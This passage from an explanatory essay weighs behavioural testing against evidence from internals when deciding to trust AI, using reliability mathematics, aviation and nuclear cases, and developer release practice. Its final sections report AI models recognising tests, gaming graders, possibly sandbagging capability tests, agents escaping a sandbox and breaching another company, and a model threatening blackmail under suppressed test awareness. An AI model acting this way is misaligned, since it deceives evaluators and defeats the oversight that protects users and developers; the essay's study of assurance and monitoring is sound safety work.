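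A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes this distinction as one between "doxastic trust" (about belief) and "pragmatic trust" (about action). It reports the view that even a reliable medical algorithm's output is rarely enough reason for a diagnosis or treatment, because the physician also has to consider the patient's situation.

### The argument from medicine

People who defend opaque AI often appeal to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Defenders argue that if trials justified relying on these drugs, careful testing can justify relying on an opaque AI system.

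Plausible mechanisms have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

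These cases refute the claim that people should never rely on something they do not understand. They also show that an incomplete account of a mechanism can be worse evidence than a good trial. But which of the two is better evidence depends on how complete the account is. Structural engineers know nearly everything that matters about the forces on a bridge, so they can rely on calculation much more than doctors can.

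The analogy with AI has limits, however. A drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in ordinary use, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. An AI developer may also replace a model every few months under the same name, while a drug sold under one name keeps the same molecule. Patients' bodies are broadly similar, although doctors often treat people whose age or other illnesses would have excluded them from the trial. The argument from medicine therefore works best for AI systems that do one fixed task, such as reading a certain type of scan.

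It also suggests a different reading of the pneumonia model, whose rule about asthma predicted deaths accurately but was dangerous to use for allocating care. A defender of opaque models can say that the hospitals needed to validate the model for the decision they meant to use it for, not to see inside it. Validation would have worked if someone had realised that predicting deaths and allocating care were different tasks, but in this case doctors noticed the difference because they could read the rule.

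### The comparison with trusting people

People trust each other without inspecting each other's brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that AI is being held to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes their argument and sets it out like this:

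1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The concern is therefore a mistake.

Psychological research offers some support for the idea of a double standard. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

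The second premise is weaker, because even when two decision makers are equally opaque, people can know much more about one of them from other sources. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers note that people share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. People can therefore expect a stranger to have goals and beliefs roughly like their own.

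This background knowledge can matter far more than an individual's record. Suppose a babysitter has worked 100 evenings without a serious incident. A judge with a uniform prior would put the chance that the next 1,000 evenings will also pass without one at only 9%. Parents are rightly more confident, because they also know how people in general treat children. If this knowledge counts as much as another 10,000 evenings without an incident, the chance rises to 91%. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new kind of AI model, since it is unclear how much it resembles people or earlier models.

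AI is easier to study than people in some ways. Evaluators can run a model thousands of times on the same input and pool the records of everyone who uses it. The comparison with people therefore shows only that AI needs a longer record or some other evidence to make up for the missing background knowledge, not that it has to be more transparent.

Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, argue that randomness in AI systems weakens three common ways of coming to trust someone. One is personal experience. If a model produces something strange once in 10,000 outputs, a user who has seen 3,000 outputs has a 74% chance of never having seen a strange one. Another is a social role, such as that of a doctor, whom patients can trust on a first visit because the profession has standards. Many AI systems have no such role. The last is other people's experience, which is less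 informative if the same request can produce a different result for each user. An auditor who observes many users for a long time can overcome some of these problems, but Chien and Danks think the auditor may need an impractically large number of observations.

People also ask each other for reasons. A model's stated reasons may not reliably reflect the computation that produced its answer, but Chater and Myers point out that people often invent their explanations after the fact too. They recommend cross-examining both by asking what would change under different assumptions and checking whether the answers stay consistent over time. This can expose careless reasoning, but they acknowledge that a system that gives consistent answers may still be deceptive.

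### Arguments that understanding is required

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues from an analysis of trust that trust requires transparency. The obvious counterexamples are things people already trust without understanding. Shen mentions heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device. If trust is more than reliance, von Eschenbach's claim could still be true, but it would not show that reliance requires transparency.

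Von Eschenbach also thinks that current explanation methods do little to make AI less opaque to most observers, and recommends instead making the whole arrangement of people and technology around an AI system more trustworthy. In practice this is close to Durán's view, which also relies on experts and institutions.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a more specific argument. It distinguishes between explaining an opaque model after the fact and using a model that people can understand from the start:

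1. An explanation of an opaque model cannot match the model in every case, because then it would be the same as the model.
2. In criminal justice or healthcare, relying on a wrong explanation can cause serious harm.
3. In many such cases, an interpretable model could do the same job.
4. People should therefore use interpretable models for these decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule that Rudin proposed on this basis, which would bar anyone from using an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they proved that no interpretable model was similarly accurate. The paper predicts that such a rule would all but end the use of opaque models for these decisions, partly because proving that no accurate interpretable model exists is much harder than failing to find one.

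If an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, the case for using it is strong, since the user gains evidence and loses little. The choice is harder when the interpretable model is less accurate. Suppose an opaque model is wrong about 5% of patients and an interpretable one about 7%. If doctors catch 10% of the opaque model's errors and 40% of the interpretable one's, errors reach 4.5% of patients with the opaque model and 4.2% with the interpretable one, so the less accurate model is slightly safer. But this depends on doctors catching more of the interpretable model's errors, and in the experiments with apartment prices, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

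Rudin's rule also offers little guidance about large language models, because nobody has an interpretable model with comparable abilities. The choice is between relying on an opaque model and not using one for the task.

Another argument for understanding is that an unsound system could imitate a sound one. If we can't distinguish the two by their test records, the difference must lie inside them, so only someone who examines their internals could find it.

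The argument shows that behavioural tests can be insufficient, but not that examining the internals is the only alternative. An imitator may fail to recognise some tests, or its training history might reveal a reason for it to behave differently when tested. Researchers also may not be able to find an internal difference, even if one exists.

### When a system surpasses the experts

Understanding a system may also provide the least reassurance where the system is most useful. In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) assume that intrinsic trust requires a model's reasoning to match what people already consider good reasoning. They argue that a model that outperforms experts must have found relationships unknown to the experts. Its reasoning then cannot match theirs, so even an expert has to take what the paper calls a leap of faith. They cite a breast-cancer model that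 outperformed six radiologists by 11.5% on a standard measure of diagnostic performance.

The claim that there is always a mismatch is too strong. A model can outperform a radiologist by applying the same criteria without getting tired. An expert can also recognise good reasoning that they could not have produced, as when a mathematician checks someone else's proof. But there is a mismatch when a model relies on statistical patterns that no expert can evaluate. Such a pattern might be a discovery or an accident of the training data, like the spoon next to the chocolate sauce.

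Frame and colleagues respond by showing users where the model and the experts disagree. In a three-month pilot, ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 received advice on sleeping better. One program ranked possible changes, such as drinking less caffeine, by rules that sleep experts had approved. A machine-learning model ranked the same changes using each participant's own data. Participants saw both rankings on one chart and decided which changes to make.

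Most participants gave more weight to the experts' rules, and only two chose changes that the model rated more highly on average than the rules did. Yet the model's ratings of the changes participants made were closely related to how much their sleep time improved (r² = 0.76), more closely than the rules' ratings were. This suggests that participants may have trusted the model too little, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten of them and no control group.

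The chart compares recommendations and does not make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Users can see from it where they need more evidence, which can come from outcomes. Suppose a model and a radiologist disagree about whether cancer is present on 50 of 1,000 scans. In each case, exactly one of them is right. If later biopsies show that the model was right in 35 cases and the radiologist in 15, the model made 20 fewer errors overall, and nobody had to check the other 950 scans to find this out. This method fails when outcomes take decades to appear or people cannot agree on what a good outcome is. A mismatch with expert reasoning is then much harder to resolve.

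### Where the positions really differ

Much of the disagreement disappears if proofs count as evidence about a system's behaviour. Shen accepts proofs from a model's design and Durán counts formal verification as evidence of reliability, so neither limits the evidence to a record of inputs and outputs. Someone who defends whitebox evidence for the predictions it yields can accept most of what they say. The remaining dispute is whether people may rely on a system when they have only such a record.

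Rudin argues that high stakes call for understanding, while regulators respond to high stakes by requiring large trials of new drugs. Both responses make sense, because higher stakes call for more evidence of whatever kind is available, so high stakes do not settle this dispute. Testing can be enough even for a nuclear protection system, which rarely has to act.

Changing conditions make more of a difference. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán concludes that algorithms may be reliable only locally. The American record could not show which differences between countries would matter. Someone who understood how the system weighed the evidence and knew how local practice differed might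 have predicted some of them.

The most important difference is whether the thing being judged can behave strategically. People came to trust aspirin, pacemakers and microscopes through use, but none of these can recognise a test. People can, and they are the only case here in which relying on behaviour sometimes fails because someone is deliberately imitating a trustworthy person. A check of Zholia Alemi's medical degree would have exposed her as an unqualified psychiatrist, and that is evidence about her history rather than her behaviour in the consulting room or the workings of her brain.

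## Combining the two in one estimate

Most people deciding whether to rely on a system know something about how it works and how it has behaved. They can use probability theory to combine this evidence into a single estimate if they can express each part as a probability.

Bertolino and Strigini do this with one equation. They treat evidence about a system's construction as a reason to believe in its freedom from fault, meaning that no possible input produces the kind of failure in question. Let p be the probability that the system is free from fault, and θ its failure rate if it is not. The system can get through T uses without failing in two ways. It may be free from fault, in which case it is certain to survive. Or it may be faulty, with probability 1 − p, and still survive because no use happens to trigger a fault, which has probability (1 − θ)^T if the uses are independent. Adding the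 two gives

P(no failure in T uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^T.

Evidence for p comes mainly from the internals, and evidence for θ comes from testing.

### Why freedom from fault matters over a long life

Suppose p is 90% and θ is 1 in 1,000. The chance of surviving 1,000 uses is then 93.7%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is 90.0%. As T grows, the second term of the equation approaches zero, so the chance of survival approaches p but never falls below it. If the system were certainly faulty, with the same θ, the chance would be 37% for 1,000 uses and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

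Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never cause an accident, an assessor can show either that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 failure-free tests by the 3/n rule, or that it has a 90% chance of being free from faults. Unlike a failure rate, which depends on how often each input occurs, the probability of being fault-free also carries over to a new setting if the range of possible inputs and the required responses stay the same.

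Testing is still necessary, because p doesn't measure how often a faulty system would fail. Suppose an aircraft's software has a 90% chance of being fault-free but, if faulty, would cause a crash on 1% of flights. The chance of a crash in the first 100 flights is then 6.3%. If tests have shown that even a faulty version would fail on at most 1 flight in 100,000, that chance is at most 0.01%. Over the whole life of the fleet, the chance of a crash could approach 10% in both cases, but the lower failure rate gives the operator much more time to find the fault.

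The difficult part is justifying a value for p. Bertolino and Strigini think a value above 90% is plausible for a very simple program that people have checked thoroughly, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for one specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. Even a proof does not make p equal to 1, because it is about a mathematical description of the program, which may differ from the real machine or from what its users need. Ideally, an assessor would know how often similar proofs had missed faults, but in 1998 nobody was collecting those statistics. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggested asking people who certify aircraft software to imagine 100 systems that had passed a certain group of checks, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those checks are meant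 to exclude.

### Updating after a clean record

A clean record makes freedom from fault more probable. A system without faults is certain to produce a clean record of n uses, while a faulty one does so with probability (1 − θ)^n. By Bayes' theorem, p becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^n).

Suppose p starts at 0.5, θ is 0.001 and the system completes 1,000 uses without failing. A faulty system would have had a 36.8% chance of doing this, so p rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.368), or about 0.73. The chance that the system survives 10,000 more uses is also about 73%, since a faulty system would almost certainly fail at least once.

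This calculation uses θ for both the chance that a faulty system fails in a test and the chance that it fails in use, which are equal only if the tests are realistic. *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) uses the term "testability" for the chance that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. If testability were only 1 in 100,000, the thousand clean tests would raise p from 50% to 50.2%, however often the system would fail in use. If a model detects every test and behaves well in it, testability is zero and p stays at 50%.

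### Assuming the worst about the failure rate

The 73% also depends on knowing that a faulty system would fail once in 1,000 uses, and assessors hardly ever know this. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao applied to correlated tests, avoids having to guess. Here the assessor states only p. The chance of m more clean uses after n clean ones is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^(n + m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^n],

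and the method looks for the θ that makes this as small as possible.

The worst θ lies between the extremes, because a faulty system with θ close to 1 would have failed already, and one with θ close to zero would hardly ever fail in future. For a p of 0.5, 1,000 clean uses and 10,000 more to come, the worst θ is about 0.00029, or one failure in 3,400 uses. A faulty system with this θ has a 75% chance of passing the first 1,000 uses but only a 4% chance of passing all 11,000. The chance of 10,000 more clean uses is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.040) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.747), or about 0.60.

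Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the probability over many values of θ cannot give a lower result. So an assessor who is right about p can count on the 60% if the uses are independent and the future resembles the past. The table gives the guaranteed chance of surviving further uses for other values. For a given p, this chance depends only on the ratio of future uses to recorded uses.

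| p before the record | As many uses again | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

If a system has run for some time without failure, an observer who started with a uniform prior gives it only about even odds of running that long again without failure. Even moderate confidence that the system has no faults raises those odds considerably. Over much longer future periods, the past record contributes less and less, and the guaranteed probability of no failure falls towards p, the probability that the system has no faults.

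A prior that seems pessimistic can make the assessor overconfident. Suppose the assessor again starts with a p of 0.5 but assumes that, if the system is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. A faulty system would then fail half the time on average, and would almost certainly have failed within 1,000 uses. A clean record over those uses therefore almost rules out a fault, and the estimated chance of surviving 10,000 more is 99.9% instead of 60%.

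The worst θ also depends on which quantity is being estimated. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking the θ that minimises the chance of surviving 10,000 uses and using it to calculate a new, supposedly cautious p. For p itself, the worst case is a fault so rare that it would not show up in the record. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that in this case even an infinite number of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection.

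*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extended the method to records that include failures, and to assessors who can state how probable each of several ranges of failure rate is. With a uniform prior, an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands must first see it handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor takes from that prior only the probabilities of three ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and assumes the worst within each, the number rises to 46,861. If one demand fails, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320. So most of the confidence in the uniform calculation came from the exact shape of the prior.

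With fewer than three ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because the failure shows that the system is not fault-free, and all the remaining probability can then be assigned to a single failure rate close to 1, which no record can change. To get any reassurance from a record that includes failures, an assessor needs separate grounds for thinking that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

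### Deploying in stages

A manufacturer can use the same calculation to decide how quickly to expand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, fix the confidence required that the next stage will pass without an accident, then work out how large that stage can be. At 95% confidence, it can be three times as large as the accident-free record so far if p is 90%, but only a fifth as large if p is 50%.

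Each stage without an accident therefore justifies a larger one. With a p of 90%, the record can quadruple at every stage, so going from 1,000 trips to a million takes five stages. With a p of 50%, the record can grow by only 20% per stage, and the same expansion takes 38 stages. The 95% applies to each stage separately. Before the expansion begins, a manufacturer with a p of 50% can count on only slightly better than even odds of completing all 38 stages without an accident.

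The manufacturer also has to convert the size of a stage from trips into time. If the number of cars is constant and p is 90%, one clean year justifies three more. If the manufacturer adds cars at a steady rate, one clean year justifies only one more, because the total number of trips grows with the square of time and so quadruples by the end of the second year. A sudden increase in production shortens the period further.

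Rushby and colleagues think the same reasoning explains how regulators can approve aircraft that nobody could test for long enough. A new type might make about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then becomes part of the evidence for the next six.

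A single accident invalidates the argument, because it shows that the system is not fault-free. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign of trouble. This sensitivity to a single accident becomes a problem once the fleet is so large that even acceptably safe cars will eventually have one. The argument also assumes that the system does not change between stages.

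*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's old record should add to confidence in its safety when it moves to new conditions. In its example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the car meets a safety target, and 90% confident that the new conditions are no harder for it than the old ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off because more driving in the old conditions cannot remove the doubt about whether the new ones are harder.

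### One tested component and one simple one

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of evidence by building a system from two parts. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

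Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed such pairs. Let A be the complex component and B the simple one. On any demand,

P(both fail) ≤ (failure rate of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

Both can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is faulty. If we cautiously assume that a faulty B fails whenever A does, the chance of joint failure is the chance that A fails on this demand and B is faulty. Whether B is faulty does not depend on which demand arrives. Someone who knows both probabilities therefore learns nothing more about whether B is faulty from seeing A fail, and can multiply the two. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

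Two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied in this way because some demands are harder than others. Suppose two components each fail once in 1,000 demands, but all their failures fall among the hardest 1% of demands, where each fails 10% of the time. They then fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or once in 10,000, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives once in a million. The true rate of joint failure equals the product of the two rates plus the covariance of the components' failure probabilities across demands, which testing each component separately does not reveal.

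In practice the assessor is unsure of both numbers. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. The drawback of a second component is that it may shut the reactor down when there is no emergency.

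### Evidence from a detector

Most whitebox evidence about neural networks is too weak to support a claim that a system is free of faults, but it can still change the estimate through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour. A detector that reads a model's activations raises an alarm for 90% of models with the behaviour and 5% of models without it. For this model, it raises no alarm. That result has a probability of 10% if the behaviour is present and 95% if it is absent, a ratio of 1 to 9.5. The odds of the behaviour fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 85.5, so its probability falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

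If the behaviour appears in one use in 10,000 and the model does not recognise tests, 1,000 clean tests would lower the suspicion only from 10% to 9.1%. It would take about 22,500 clean tests to lower it as much as the detector's negative result does. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios, and the 1,000 tests and the detector's result together lower the suspicion to 1.0%.

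The 90% detection rate usually comes from tests on models with deliberately planted behaviours, and the detector may do worse on behaviours that nobody planted. If it would catch only 40% of those, a negative result lowers the suspicion to 6.6%. A developer who thinks the two rates are equally likely should use their average, 65%, which puts the suspicion at 3.9% after a negative result.

A detector's overall accuracy is also not enough for this calculation. Suppose two detectors each make 15 errors on 100 models with the behaviour and 100 without. One misses 10 cases and raises 5 false alarms, as in the example. The other misses 5 and raises 10 false alarms. If the first raises no alarm, a 10% suspicion falls to 1.2%, while if the second raises none, it falls to 0.6%. Salako and Muhammad's criticism of coarse error records for self-driving cars applies here too.

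### Errors that affect both kinds of evidence

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the two kinds of evidence is wrong if the same mistake can affect both. On Ariane 5, neither the analysis of the code nor the tests of the guidance unit used the new trajectory, so the tests could not reveal the error in the analysis.

Suppose that tests and a detector each miss 10% of models with a hidden behaviour, and never raise a false alarm. If their misses are independent, only 1% of such models pass both, and two clean results lower the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to 0.11%. But suppose that 5% of such models have a property that defeats both methods, such as a trigger missing from both the tests and the detector's training examples. If each method still misses 10% overall and their other misses are independent, 5.3% of these models pass both, and the probability falls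 only to 0.58%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from models with the shared property, so improving either method on other models hardly reduces it.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared errors by adding a term C, the probability that something such as a misunderstood requirement makes both components useless. The bound on joint failure becomes roughly C plus the product of A's failure rate and B's probability of imperfection. They suggest a cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for C, which raises the earlier result from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If A's rate and B's probability were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Assessors in Britain commonly refuse to accept any claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, for much the same reason.

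An incident in 2005 shows how two parts can fail as a pair even when one of them works. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one in charge was generating the right commands for the pumps but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure.

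The argument for a system's safety may itself contain a mistake. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine an analysis that puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion per flight. If the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the true figure could then be as high as 1 in 1,000, the risk on the next flight is up to

0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5.

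This is 10,000 times higher than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so changing the claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion would have almost no effect on the estimate. A clean record reduces the doubt only slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 clean flights before their overall estimate, including the remaining doubt, falls to 1 in 10,000.

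A claim about reliability can be too optimistic even when it is weaker than the evidence seems to support. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* examines the argument that someone who is 99% confident in a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 can safely claim 1 in 1,000. That leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, and if nothing limits how much higher, the system might fail every time. The chance of failure on the next use could then be just over 1%, ten times the claimed rate. To claim 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt below 0.1% or find evidence, such as a clean record, that rules out the worst cases.

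### When the evidence conflicts

If a system fails in a way that an analysis ruled out, the analysis was wrong or did not apply. Under the updating rule, a single real failure reduces the probability that the system is free of faults to zero. Before accepting this, an assessor should check that the program judging the results was correct and that the analysis covered that kind of failure. A failure caused by a broken cable, for instance, does not refute a claim about software. If the failure was real, the developers can repair the fault, but the repaired system is a new one and needs a new p. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work suggesting a more cautious policy of keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair achieved nothing.

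The opposite conflict arises when a system passes its tests but its internals look suspicious. Suppose the detector in the earlier example raises an alarm. An alarm is 18 times as probable if the behaviour is present as if it is absent, so the probability that the model has the behaviour rises from 10% to 67%. The model has also passed 300 tests. Assume, as in the earlier table on test-dependent systems, that a model with the behaviour misbehaves in a fifth of the tests it does not recognise. The probability stays at 67% if such a model recognises every test, but falls to 52% if it recognises 99% of them and to 9% if it recognises 95%. A majority vote between the two kinds of evidence, or a rule that one kind always prevails, would get some of these cases wrong.

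A conflict can also suggest what to test next. If an account of the internals implies that a model fails whenever a date is after 2030, a few tests with such dates are more informative than thousands of ordinary ones. If the model passes them, the account is probably wrong, unless the model treated the dates as a sign of a test. A detector that only raises an alarm is less useful here because it doesn't identify which inputs to try.

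Littlewood and Rushby accept that the complex component of a pair will sometimes fail. They think such failures should reduce confidence in the simple component only if they suggest that the developers misunderstood what both components were supposed to do.

### How far freedom from fault applies to a large neural network

For a broad kind of failure, such as giving a wrong answer, the probability that a large language model is free from faults is practically zero. The survival equation then reduces to (1 − θ)^T, which has no floor. Bertolino and Strigini also thought that large conventional programs, such as word processors, had practically no chance of being fault-free. Bishop and colleagues, in their work on staged deployment, do not expect the control software of self-driving cars to be fault-free either, partly because it depends so heavily on machine learning.

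The claim is more plausible for a simple component placed around the network. Suppose a language model pays a company's invoices, and a separate program of a few lines blocks any payment above £500. An engineer can confirm that the model can't make a larger payment by checking that the program works and that there is no way around it, without understanding the model. But these checks don't show that smaller payments go to the right people. Bishop and colleagues see the same limit in self-driving cars. A monitor that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close could be simple enough to verify, and in a mine or factory it might cover most of the danger. But on public roads, dangerous situations are often too complex for a simple monitor to detect or resolve.

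Another approach is to replace freedom from fault with a failure rate too low to matter. Zhao and colleagues call this quasi-perfection. If ε is that rate, and p is now the probability that the system achieves it, the survival equation becomes

P(no failure in T uses) ≥ p(1 − ε)^T + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^T.

With an ε of 1 in 100 million, the factor (1 − ε)^T is 99% after a million uses, so the floor is still close to p. After a billion uses, the factor is about 1 in 22,000, so the floor is close to zero. A widely used language model can reach a billion uses quickly.

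Bishop and colleagues apply this idea to the first road tests of a self-driving car. Their imagined developer is 80% confident that accidents occur at most once in 100 million kilometres, and requires 90% confidence that each stage will be free of accidents. Each stage can then cover up to three times the distance already driven without an accident. One car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month, three cars drive in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 car-months, the developer can justify another 39, or about four months with nine cars. The approximation is acceptable for roughly the first 100 car-months, during which an accident rate at the limit would add only about 1% to the risk. After that, the developer needs better evidence about the rate itself, for example from simulation or further verification.

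For a language model, a mechanistic estimate could in principle provide evidence for a very small ε. In the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, p would be the probability that the conditions are independent. But ε, unlike freedom from fault, depends on which inputs people choose, so even a very small ε gives no assurance against deliberate attacks.

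## How developers and evaluators use both on current models

Before releasing a model, AI developers run many tests, gather whatever else they know about it, and judge whether all this evidence is enough to justify the release. They rarely use a formula to combine the evidence. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on that model, the blogger thezvi writes that this approach is becoming more common at all the leading companies, but that it works only if the people in charge take safety seriously.

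Most of the published evidence is about behaviour. Developers use internals mainly for monitoring and for checking whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which is an output they read as a sign of the process behind it.

### How a release decision is made

A new OpenAI model goes through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review to reach the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

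During training, when OpenAI is less certain how the model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. As the model gets broader access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour. People with a commercial interest in releasing the model make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

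Developers can hold back a model because of how it behaves in tests. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters reported that safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are faults in behaviour, so the decision appears to have been a blackbox judgement, which OpenAI could make without knowing what caused the faults.

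Google DeepMind has published a safety case based entirely on behavioural tests. In outline, the argument of *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* is:

1. To scheme successfully, a model has to be able to work out what situation it is in and get around oversight.
2. The model does not succeed in tests of these abilities.
3. It is therefore very unlikely to be capable of scheming successfully once deployed.

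This argument is attractive because nobody has to find out what the model is trying to achieve. Its weak point is the second step, since a model might fail on purpose, or the testers might not draw out everything it can do. The argument also stops working when models improve. The paper made the case for the Gemini models of its time, but thezvi quotes Google as saying it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

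Google therefore needed evidence about what Argon tends to do as well as what it can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Thezvi notes that Argon is much more aware of evaluations than its predecessors, and that evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. The lack of sabotage in those tests is therefore weaker evidence than the same result would be for an earlier model.

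### What evidence from internals has changed

OpenAI and Google both run detectors on their models' activations. At OpenAI, these detectors are the first layer of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene.

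OpenAI tested this system on records of an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the test, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, when the company already knew what kind of failure to look for. In September, a model in training found a new way to reach the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. That is better evidence, but both results are for all the layers together, so they don't show how much the detectors contributed. Used this way, evidence from internals helps OpenAI decide where to look, but it doesn't support a general claim that a model is safe.

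Examining models' internals has done more to change how researchers interpret clean test records. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model threatened blackmail only after researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Its clean record therefore seems to have depended at least partly on recognising the test.

Such an experiment does not give a failure rate for real use, because suppressing a representation puts the model into a state that no user would produce. It may also damage the model. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 200 ordinary test runs, but misbehaves in 12 of 200 runs with test awareness suppressed and in 1 of 200 after a random change of the same size to its activations. Damage then probably doesn't explain the 12 cases. An evaluator could report that the model misbehaves in up to about 1.5% of ordinary tests, by the 3/n rule, and in about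 6% with test awareness suppressed. The second figure might be closer to the rate in real use, but only if the model does not suspect a test there and suppressing the representation has the same effect as not suspecting one.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 used the model's internal representations to estimate how often awareness of being tested influenced its choices. Intervening on those representations could also show how much the choices would have changed, and in which direction.

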